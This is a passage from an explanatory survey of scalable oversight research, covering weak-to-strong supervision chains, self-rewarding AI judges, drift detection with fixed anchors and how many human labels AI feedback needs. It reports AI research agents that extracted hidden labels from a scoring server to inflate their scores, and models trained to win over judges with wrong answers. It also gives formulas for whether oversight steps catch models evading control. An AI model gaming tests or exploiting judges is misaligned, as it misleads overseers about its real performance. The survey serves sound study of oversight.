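A narrow test may not detect such changes. In another experiment, two small language models trained only on each other's data. One summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each model's scores on its own task barely changed, while its scores on the other model's inputs improved. Zhang and colleagues describe their set-ups as stress tests. They show that more human choice doesn't always help, but they don't measure how often it does harm.

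The two models' outputs may also become more alike. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) extend the analysis to networks of many models, without human choice, and find that sharing synthetic data reduces the differences between them. A user comparing several companies' models may then be choosing among similar answers.

### What choosing can bring back

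People can choose only among the outputs a model offers. If the model still gives a good answer occasionally, their choices can make it common again over several rounds. When people choose among K candidates, one round can multiply an output's share by at most K. With four candidates, an answer the model gives once in 1,000 attempts needs at least five rounds to become its usual answer, even if everyone who sees it picks it.

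Rarer answers can drop out of the sample before anyone sees them, as they do in loops without human choice. Once a model stops expressing a minority's view, members of that minority can't restore it by choosing among the model's outputs. Someone has to write the view down again, or the developer has to return to older human text that contains it.

A choice also ranks the candidates without showing whether any is good enough. If all four answers flatter the user, choosing one rewards the flattery the user liked best. A "none of these" button would reveal the problem, but the developer would still need people to write or edit an answer so that the next model had a better one to learn from.

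## Weaker models supervising stronger ones over several steps

Choosing among a model's answers works only if people can tell which answer is better, and they often can't for a long mathematical proof or a large program. One proposal is for people to supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, which then supervises a more capable one, and so on. Each step is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a more capable model trains on labels from a less capable one. The proposal depends on each model becoming better than its supervisor, which the data processing inequality might seem to forbid.

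### How a student can beat its teacher

A weak teacher's labels would limit what its student can learn only if the student had no other source of information. But student models have already learned from pretraining data, which doesn't come from the teacher. A student pretrained on many chess games may have learned far more about chess than its teacher has. The labels then only have to indicate which part of that knowledge the developer wants.

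In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested weak-to-strong generalization on hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Only students from later checkpoints beat their weak supervisors. Yao and colleagues argue that pretraining is the most important factor for language models, though other theorists have described students that can beat a teacher without it.

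A student can also beat its teacher by averaging out random mistakes, which takes no extra information. Suppose the correct answers follow one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and any two rules disagree on half of all questions. A teacher that knows the rule but gets 20% of its labels wrong at random scores 80%. A student that picks the rule fitting the most labels needs about 110 labels to find the right rule 99% of the time, and when it does, it scores 100%. As with pooled human labels, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that follow a pattern. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) showed the difference in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using science questions and two kinds of faulty labels with the same accuracy. When the mistakes were random, the student ended up well above the accuracy of its labels. When they came from a weaker model whose predictions the student could reproduce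 exactly, the student hardly improved on its labels.

Yao and colleagues derive the resulting ceiling in a simplified model where the student must learn a single direction in its input. Let r be the student's distance from the correct direction. Once pretraining has brought the student close enough, training pulls it towards the correct direction with a strength of at least μr, while the teacher's bias pushes back with a strength of at most φ. The student is therefore guaranteed to keep improving only while r is greater than φ/μ, however many labels it sees.

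Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) make different assumptions in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* and also find an error that more data doesn't remove. But in their model, an idealised procedure could recover the right answers by combining the student's pretraining with the weak labels, so the usual training methods are failing to extract information that is available. They doubt that their procedure would be practical for real language models.

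### Performance gap recovered

To measure how far a student gets beyond its teacher, Burns and colleagues compare three scores: the teacher's, the student's after training on the teacher's labels, and the score the same student reaches after training on correct labels, called the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

It is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

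In one of their experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that labelled 56.6% of a set of photographs correctly. A newer vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. A smaller student was less accurate, at 60.7%, but had a higher PGR, 0.58, because it reached only 63.7% when trained on correct labels. Both students had been pretrained on images without class labels.

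The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, covering areas such as common sense and ethics, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, an added training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. PGR was much lower for predicting which chatbot answer people preferred, usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

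PGR omits a useful comparison with how well the student would have done without weak labels. In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model before fine-tuning, so a student that beats its teacher may still not have benefited from the weak labels.

The language results may also overstate how well the method works, because today's students are poor at imitating weaker models. Larger students copied their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones. When the team wrote the teacher's label into each question, so that the student could repeat it, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may easily imitate human mistakes, since pretraining teaches them to predict what people write. Human supervision of a stronger model could then work less well than these experiments suggest.

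### Taking several smaller steps

Burns and colleagues found that on chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size, but was near zero for the weakest teachers. So they tried bootstrapping, using two intermediate-sized models between the smallest and the largest instead of training the largest directly on the smallest one's labels. Each student labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the next.

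Bootstrapping worked in chess, where accuracy kept rising with student size over three smaller steps but levelled off with a single large one. Gains were small in early tests on the language tasks and absent in predicting human preferences. In those two settings, a wider gap between teacher and student had not lowered PGR, so smaller steps had less to fix. The team concluded in 2023 that naive bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

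A more recent experiment found no benefit from intermediate models. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. The student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher scored each token. Every student beat its smaller teacher at its best point in training. But every chain through intermediate sizes peaked below direct training from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate. For the largest student, the chain reached 76.8% and direct training reached 77.7%. Among teachers with equal scores, the smaller ones were more useful, which may explain why the intermediate teachers didn't help.

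These are peak scores, and a developer needs correct answers to know when to stop training at the peak. Students of the smallest teacher declined most clearly after their peak, while the score they were training on kept rising. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Stopping at the best point, which they needed the true labels to find, raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points.

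### The arithmetic of many steps

If a chain works only when every step works, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of five independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 77% of the time. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. However, a small step is more likely to succeed than a large one.

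Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the two effects together. They rate capability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Let G be the total gap between the first overseer and the final model, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage over a model of equal capability. In the simplest version of their formula, each step succeeds with probability

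p = 1/(1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400)),

and the whole chain with probability pⁿ. For a gap of 800 points, this gives the following chances of success.

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Extra steps help only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight. If an overseer has no advantage over a model of its own level, even a tiny step succeeds only half the time, and each added step makes the chain as a whole more likely to fail. If it has an advantage, several steps are better than one, though adding more eventually stops helping.

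Human review between steps could change these figures considerably. If reviewers caught half of the failed steps and the developer repeated them, the five-step chain would succeed 88% of the time instead of 77%. This illustrative calculation, like the table, assumes that steps fail independently, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. For example, a bias that gets through one step becomes part of the next overseer, which is then less likely to flag it.

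The formula also treats each step as a complete success or a complete failure. This better fits a model trying to evade control than the chess and mathematics chains, where a poor step loses some accuracy and the next student may recover part of it.

### Filtering out the teacher's mistakes

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got much larger gains from a chess chain by discarding labels that the teacher had probably got wrong. Their filter is a small neural network that uses the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They train it on the teacher's attempts at questions with known answers, each marked right or wrong. The filter then scores the teacher's answers to new, unlabelled questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

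The first teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the answers its filter selected were correct. The filter can be this selective because unlabelled puzzles are plentiful. A teacher that is right 6.9% of the time would have to attempt about 690,000 puzzles to produce the roughly 47,500 correct answers in a training set of 50,000.

The team then used each student as the next teacher, up to Qwen3-14B. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each of three students solved.

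| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from 0.6B, no filter | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, no filter | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One step from 0.6B, with filter | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, with filter | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest model, the chain added 4.1 points with the filter and only 1.0 without it.

The filtered chain also beat training on correct labels, but the two students trained on different puzzles. When the team kept the puzzles from the one-step filtered run and replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the 14B student scored 43.6 instead of 44.1. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the filter picked, not from the teacher's answers. The filter tended to pick easier puzzles, but a random selection of similar difficulty didn't help the larger students, so difficulty alone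 doesn't explain the advantage.

The 14B student scored 38.1 after training on an unfiltered random sample of the first teacher's labels, close to the 40.0 it reached with correct labels, even though presumably more than 90% of the sampled labels were wrong. Before training, the students scored zero because they often failed to write a valid move. Much of the training probably taught them the required format, and their chess ability came from pretraining.

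This chain needed correct answers well beyond its first generation. Each filter reads one teacher's activations, so every new teacher needs its own filter, trained on puzzles with known solutions. In a separate test, a filter trained on 1,000 such puzzles ranked a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on 50,000. The method also can't start without known answers. The team used 10,000 solved puzzles to teach the first teacher to write moves properly.

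Filtering also works better in some settings than in others. A 13-billion-parameter student from the OLMo2 family scored 41.5 with filtered labels and 54.5 with correct ones. A filter trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions ranked right answers above wrong ones only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer therefore couldn't train a filter on chess, where solutions are easy to obtain, and expect it to recognise good moral judgments.

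### AI agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a preference dataset marked as better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost roughly $18,000.

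The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score. Outside information entered through those scores. If a test has 1,000 questions and the score depends only on how many predictions are right, there are 1,001 possible scores, so each one can carry up to about 10 bits of information about the hidden labels. A few hundred submissions could in principle reveal all the labels.

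Some agents extracted labels directly by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell. This gave them the right answers for the five examples they were least sure of. Others trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Even if every training label in such a chain came from a model, the hidden labels would still determine which model was kept in each generation.

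Anthropic's project summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team disqualified entries that gamed the test. But legitimate entries also relied on the test scores, because the agents kept ideas that raised PGR and dropped those that didn't. The hidden correct labels therefore helped select the winning method, even though it trains the student without them. So a PGR of 0.97 is not evidence that a chain can do this well on weak labels alone.

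Data that played no part in the search provides a better test of the methods. On such data, the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human-tuned result for code, although the team allowed some adjustment of its settings. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely, and they tried only one idea at that scale.

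Besides providing the labels, people gave each agent a different research direction and inspected the methods for cheating. Without the different directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic also chose the problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

### Task accuracy and fidelity to values

A chess chain, like a chain that learns from software tests, can improve without showing whether it would preserve human values. The preference tasks come closer to testing this, but their results were much weaker when no hidden labels guided the search. The simplest method reached a PGR of about 0.1 in 2023, and the tuned methods in the 2026 project reached 0.23 on different models and data.

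Even a perfect score on those tasks would mean only that the student predicts the recorded preferences as well as it could have with correct labels. It wouldn't show that a model trained on the student's judgments would act on those preferences. Burns and colleagues trained such judges but didn't use them to train another model, and they listed as an open question whether the judges would remain reliable when used that way.

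An average can also hide the loss of one group's values. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student matches the ceiling except on the 5% of questions that concern a religious minority, where it gets 20% right instead of 80%. It still scores 77% overall, for a PGR of 0.85, which looks like a success. Filtering could cause such a loss, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend checking whether their filters favour or suppress particular viewpoints.

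Above all, nobody can calculate PGR without correct labels, because the ceiling depends on them. Developers therefore can't use it on questions people can't judge, which are the reason for building the chain. They could still set aside human verdicts on easier questions and test each generation against them, but success on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on hard puzzles than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test.

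## AI judges trained on their own verdicts

In a weak-to-strong chain, each student gets its labels from a different model. In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and judges them, and the results train the next generation to do both. If people supply nothing after the start, the model's standards as a judge can drift, and its own scores won't show the drift.

### How self-rewarding training works

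Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, keeping only examples whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then had four steps.

1. The model writes four answers to each new request.
2. It scores each answer out of 5 against a written list of criteria, three times over, and averages the scores.
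3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each request form a training pair.
4. Training makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, and the resulting model starts the next round.

When GPT-4 compared their answers, the model after one round beat its predecessor 56% to 12%, and the rest were ties. After another round, the new model won 48% to 13%. The method didn't help with mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it mainly taught the model to use its existing knowledge better. A closed loop allows that kind of gain. This loop wasn't fully closed, though, because the team used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training.

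### Drift toward leniency and toward strictness

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model compares pairs of its own judgments and trains as a judge on the better ones. Over four rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 23% to 39%. The judge also became more lenient. When comparing two judgments, the model preferred the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After two rounds, the average score it gave to answers from an unchanged model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

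Li and colleagues saw drift in the opposite direction. Their judge had to infer a user's requirements from a conversation, then decide whether an answer met them. They trained each version on the previous version's outputs and had every version judge the same answers. The acceptance rate fell each round until the judge rejected nearly everything, even though its criticisms looked plausible in any one round. Their account is one paragraph about ongoing work and gives no model name, number of rounds or acceptance rates. It is evidence that this kind of drift can happen, but not of how fast or how often.

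Li and colleagues present the result as an instance of the closed-loop theorem. But the theorem doesn't predict that a judge will become stricter, and a stricter judge hasn't necessarily lost information. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve and the judge at first accepts the better half. If its standard rises by half a standard deviation each round, the acceptance rate falls from 50% to 31%, 16%, 7%, 2% and 0.6%. The judge may still rank the answers perfectly, in which case the developer could lower the standard. However, if the next model sees only the verdicts, each verdict at the 0.6% acceptance rate carries at most about 0.05 bits of information.

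### Wrong answers that convince the judge

A judge can also become less reliable because the answers it judges change. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, accepted or rejected each answer, and was then trained to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without first working through the problem.

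Zhou checked the verdicts with a hidden-anchor audit, which compares each final answer with the known correct one. The judge never saw the correct answers, and they weren't used in training. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between pass rate and accuracy didn't grow, so rewarding accepted answers probably caused the growth.

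Other judges also accepted the new mistakes more often. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, accepted 57% of the wrong answers from before training and 77% of those from afterwards. Zhou also tried a panel of models from three different families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 44% to 55%. As in the layered relay, a vote gives little protection against errors that the voters share.

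The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, since a judge can at most accept everything. With 20% accuracy the limit is 0.8, and the measured gap was 0.74. In a test where the model could reason at length, it began with 84% accuracy and the gap was 0.09. The headline result therefore comes from conditions where most answers were wrong, so a large gap was possible. Even then the failure isn't certain, since only three of five runs with another model, Gemma-3-12B, showed it. On contested questions of value, a developer wouldn't know the accuracy and so couldn't calculate the limit.

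In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. Accuracy on the same kind of mathematics problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on the true answers. When they continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the answers filled up with empty assurances that they were correct. A panel of four judges didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented it, and doing so in 10% of cases kept accuracy stable.

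Freezing the judge keeps its standards fixed, but a model can still learn to exploit the judge. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two of the frozen judges that Rentschler and Roberts tried. By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a frozen judge whose average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy over 25,600 answers. The researchers had calibrated that judge on answers from four other models, and it was slightly cautious from the start.

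### Making the judge answer first

Zhou proposes making the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the one it is assessing. The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when a prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, even though the other answer remained visible. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches will approve a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong.

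Zhou also used a version of this judge as the training reward, hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audits. This prevented the false improvement, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The judge has to be able to solve the problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them as a judge, although it got only about 20% right under the restrictions on its answers. In a programming test, Zhou had judges with no further training choose among 16 candidate programs. Having the judge answer first cut the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

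The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended questions to future work. On a question of value, having the judge commit to its own answer first might stop a persuasive answer from swaying it, but wouldn't remove the judge's own bias, because a judge that prefers flattery would probably write a flattering answer too.

### A guarantee of confidence

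The failures seem to conflict with a theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gives conditions under which repeated self-rewarding succeeds. Success here means the model becomes confident in its own most likely answer. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already assigns to it, so the model never writes a judgment or applies any criteria.

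Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the reward and the penalty for moving away from the current model have equal weight, each round of training squares the odds of A. A's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not people prefer A.

The theorem covers learning from finite samples. After T rounds with n training pairs each, consider the prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their share is at most

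(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. c is the lowest probability of any top answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its closest rival. The theorem assumes that c and γ are both above zero, that the penalty for moving away from the current model is small enough, and that the model class includes the ideal result of the update.

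More data per round makes the model more reliably confident. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which Fu and colleagues take as the reason self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. But under their definitions, c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c and the second term in the brackets can't exceed the first. For a given c, extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound.

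Correctness and human preference don't appear in the formula. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and don't aim at an external preference. A model that confidently gives the wrong answer to every question could satisfy the guarantee, so the theorem is compatible with the failures Zhou found.

Experiments on rewards of this type show the same limitation. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On a large problem set, five such rewards produced early gains followed by decline, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Their analysis excludes models that score their own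 answers in words, as Yuan and colleagues' model did, so it applies to that method only by analogy.

### Fixed anchors for detecting drift

A hidden audit needs an answer key. If there isn't one, a developer can use human ratings of a fixed set of answers, called anchors. Yitao Li designed such a test in *Who Drifted* (2026) for companies that use an AI judge to monitor a product. When the scores fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have changed.

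People rate the anchors once, before monitoring starts. The main set-up has 200 anchors, and after every five new answers from the product, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. The anchors stay the same, so a worse product can't affect their scores. If the average score shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

The statistical test works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on the judge's scores having moved in a particular direction, using only past results to set the stake. The test raises an alarm if the money reaches 100 units. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. For chatbot answers rated on five qualities, ten tests run at once, one for each quality and direction, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the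 monitoring continues. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every rescoring, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing changed.

A separate test monitors the product's scores. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the product test does, or no more than a set number of items after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the product. Yitao Li tried this on chatbot answers and text summaries, using two real changes to a judge: a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made scores slightly more lenient, and a stricter prompt. The table shows how often the method correctly reported a change in the judge.

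| Change and anchor set-up | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 200 anchors, one rescored every 5 items | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| New model, 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, 200 anchors, one rescored every 5 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The stricter-prompt results allow the anchor alarm to follow the product alarm by up to 300 items. In half of those runs the product had also got worse, but the method reports only the judge's change, because product scores from a changed judge aren't trustworthy.

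Having too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which can be worse than a missed alarm. In a test with a larger, artificial change to the judge, the smaller set-up wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. The product test had reacted to the judge's harsher scores before the anchor test did.

These experiments tested changes of model and prompt, not a judge trained on its own verdicts. Applying the method to a chain of judges is an extrapolation, but a simple one. A developer could have each new judge rescore every anchor before it labels any training data.

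### What the anchors miss

The test detects whether the judge's average score has changed, but not whether the judge agrees with people. It compares the current average gap between judge and human scores with the gap at the start. The human scores are the same both times, so they cancel out, leaving only the change in the judge's average. A judge that flattered users from the start would therefore pass if its bias stayed the same, and a judge that became less biased could trigger an alarm. The developer still needs the human ratings to tell whether a change brought the judge closer to human opinion.

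Using the anchors to train the judge would make them less useful as a check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that ended up fitting the ten cases its developers tuned it on rather than human judgment in general. A developer who wants to correct the judge with human labels therefore needs a set separate from the anchors.

The main weakness of Yitao Li's test is that it can't detect a change on cases that the anchors don't cover. It is also weak at detecting a judge that changes only on, say, programming questions, because it pools all topics. If such questions make up a tenth of the anchors, the average shift is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes roughly 100 times as many rescorings. The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash typically took about 100 rescorings to detect on chatbot answers, so the same shift confined to a tenth of them might take 10,000.

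A fixed judge can also come to agree less with people because the incoming cases or the company's policies have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". Testing the judge on the anchors doesn't detect this, because neither the judge nor the anchors have changed. The anchors' labels can also go out of date as human standards change. In both cases, the developer has to ask people to judge current examples and add them to the anchor set, so even a system that only detects drift needs some new human input.

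## How many human labels AI feedback needs

Developers who replace most human labelling with AI judges still have to decide how many human labels to keep. Some systems have used only a few thousand, which their developers often report as a small percentage of the training data. These percentages leave out human data that reached the model by other routes, and they don't carry over from one system to another.

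### Systems that started with a few thousand labels

NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated examples to turn its Nemotron-4 340B model into an assistant. Models generated more than 98% of the data for this stage, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). NVIDIA used half of the human examples for instruction tuning. The other half were ratings of answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, which it used to train a reward model. The reward model then filtered synthetic conversations and ranked most of the synthetic answers. The last stage of preference training used 300,000 examples, 30 times the number of human ratings.

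The human ratings seem to have mattered a great deal. NVIDIA at first prompted a language model to compare answers. On benchmark questions where good and bad answers are hard to tell apart, this kind of judge was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. The two judges may have differed in other ways, so the ratings may not explain the whole gap.

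The synthetic data came from a chain of models. Mistral's assistant Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct wrote the first batch. NVIDIA trained an early version of Nemotron on that batch, and the resulting model outperformed Mixtral and wrote the next one. Pretraining continued in the meantime, so each generation also started from a better base model.

The figure of 20,000 leaves out much of the human input, which entered this chain at several points. Mistral had already trained Mixtral to follow instructions, and NVIDIA's count doesn't include any human labels that Mistral used. NVIDIA trained Nemotron's base model on 9 trillion tokens of text and code, including books, news and scientific papers. Some prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots, and NVIDIA used answer keys to judge which solutions to mathematics problems were right.

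In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) tried to do without an outside teacher. They began with the base version of Llama 3 8B and 9,000 labelled examples, of which 5,000 were sample answers from a public dataset and 4,000 were human ratings of answers. The first round of training used only the sample answers. In each of the next ten rounds, models wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, a judge built from the same base model picked the best, and the team retrained the base model on all the data so far. GPT-4o gave the final model's answers an average score of 8.22, compared with 8.25 for Meta's assistant version of Llama 3 8B, which was trained with millions of human annotations.

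Most of the improvement came from the first round, which raised the base model's score from 4.00 to 7.94. The ten rounds of synthetic data added the remaining 0.28 points, about 7% of the total gain. Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge from pretraining, and that a few examples were enough to draw it out.

Their recipe also drew on human judgment indirectly. They chose settings such as the number of answers per prompt using scores from Armo, a reward model from another group. Armo's preference data therefore influenced the method even though it wasn't in the training set, much as hidden labels guided Anthropic's research agents. In later rounds, two early checkpoints trained only on the sample answers wrote two-thirds of the candidates. When the latest model wrote all of them, it made up more facts.

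A judge with a high average score can still be weak on difficult comparisons. Training the ALMA judge on its own scores raised its accuracy on reasoning questions from 89% to 92%, but its accuracy on the hard chat comparisons stayed at about 54%. Yasunaga and colleagues tested mainly helpfulness and accuracy, and left a closer study of safety to future work. They also acknowledge that human input can't be eliminated entirely.

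### Asking people about the doubtful cases

A few thousand human labels are more useful if people label the examples that the AI got wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each pair, then trained a reward model on those picks. A reward model learns the most common patterns in its labels first, so when its scores contradict a training label, that label is probably wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly and sends people pairs from the next most doubtful group. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, counting each human label four times, and repeats the process.

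The first test used a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Targeted human labels on 6% of them, or about 9,700, raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The second test used about 93,000 comparisons of text summaries, and targeted labels on 7% of them, or about 6,500, raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Per label, the targeted labels raised accuracy about 16 times as much as labels on randomly chosen comparisons in the first test, and about 5 times as much in the second.

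Even if all 9,700 labels had corrected mistakes, they would have directly fixed only 6% of the dataset. Most of the 15-point gain therefore came from the reward model generalising from the corrections.

The human labels needed extra weight to have this effect. In a test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the first dataset rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels without giving them extra weight or removing doubtful AI labels gave 75.8%. When the human labels were given extra weight and doubtful AI labels were removed, accuracy reached 87.7%. This fits the earlier finding that the effect of a consistent bias depends on the share of human data.

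However, these experiments reused existing human labels. Both datasets already contained a human choice for every pair, and the team revealed the choices for the pairs that the method selected. Beforehand, the team had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, 25% in the chatbot dataset and 20% in the summary dataset. The resulting labels served as both the human corrections and the ground truth for measuring accuracy.

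The results therefore show how well a reward model can recover labels that another reward model has already made more predictable. Reaching 89.6% agreement with people's original choices would probably be much harder. Preparing the target labels also took every human label in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer starting from nothing would need only 6% of them.

Xu and colleagues reversed the labels because both datasets are known to contain many human errors. To show that this helped, they report that a chatbot trained on the altered labels beat its starting model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, so the win rates may not reflect what people would prefer. Some of the reversed labels may also have been honest disagreements, in which case reversing them removed minority views before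 the experiment began.

Targeting can also miss errors that the AI labeler makes consistently. If GPT-4o consistently preferred flattering answers, the reward model would easily learn that preference and agree with the labels, so the method wouldn't send those pairs to people. As a safeguard, people check a sample from the confident region, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. It would reveal a severe mismatch but could easily miss a modest bias.

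### Correcting the average with a random human sample

A random sample can measure a consistent bias, because it includes cases on which the AI is confident and wrong. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People then check 400 of these at random and approve 70% of them, while the judge had approved 78% of the same 400. The human labels are on average 8 points lower, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 72%. In general,

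estimate = average AI label + average (human label − AI label),

where the first average covers all the answers and the second covers only those that people checked.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) used a version of this correction for language systems, and statisticians now call the method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. The proof assumes that the checked answers are representative and that the human labels are correct.

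Without such a correction, even a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They used GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on a broad knowledge test, to rank a set of better models, some of them invented for the demonstration. The ranking was badly distorted.

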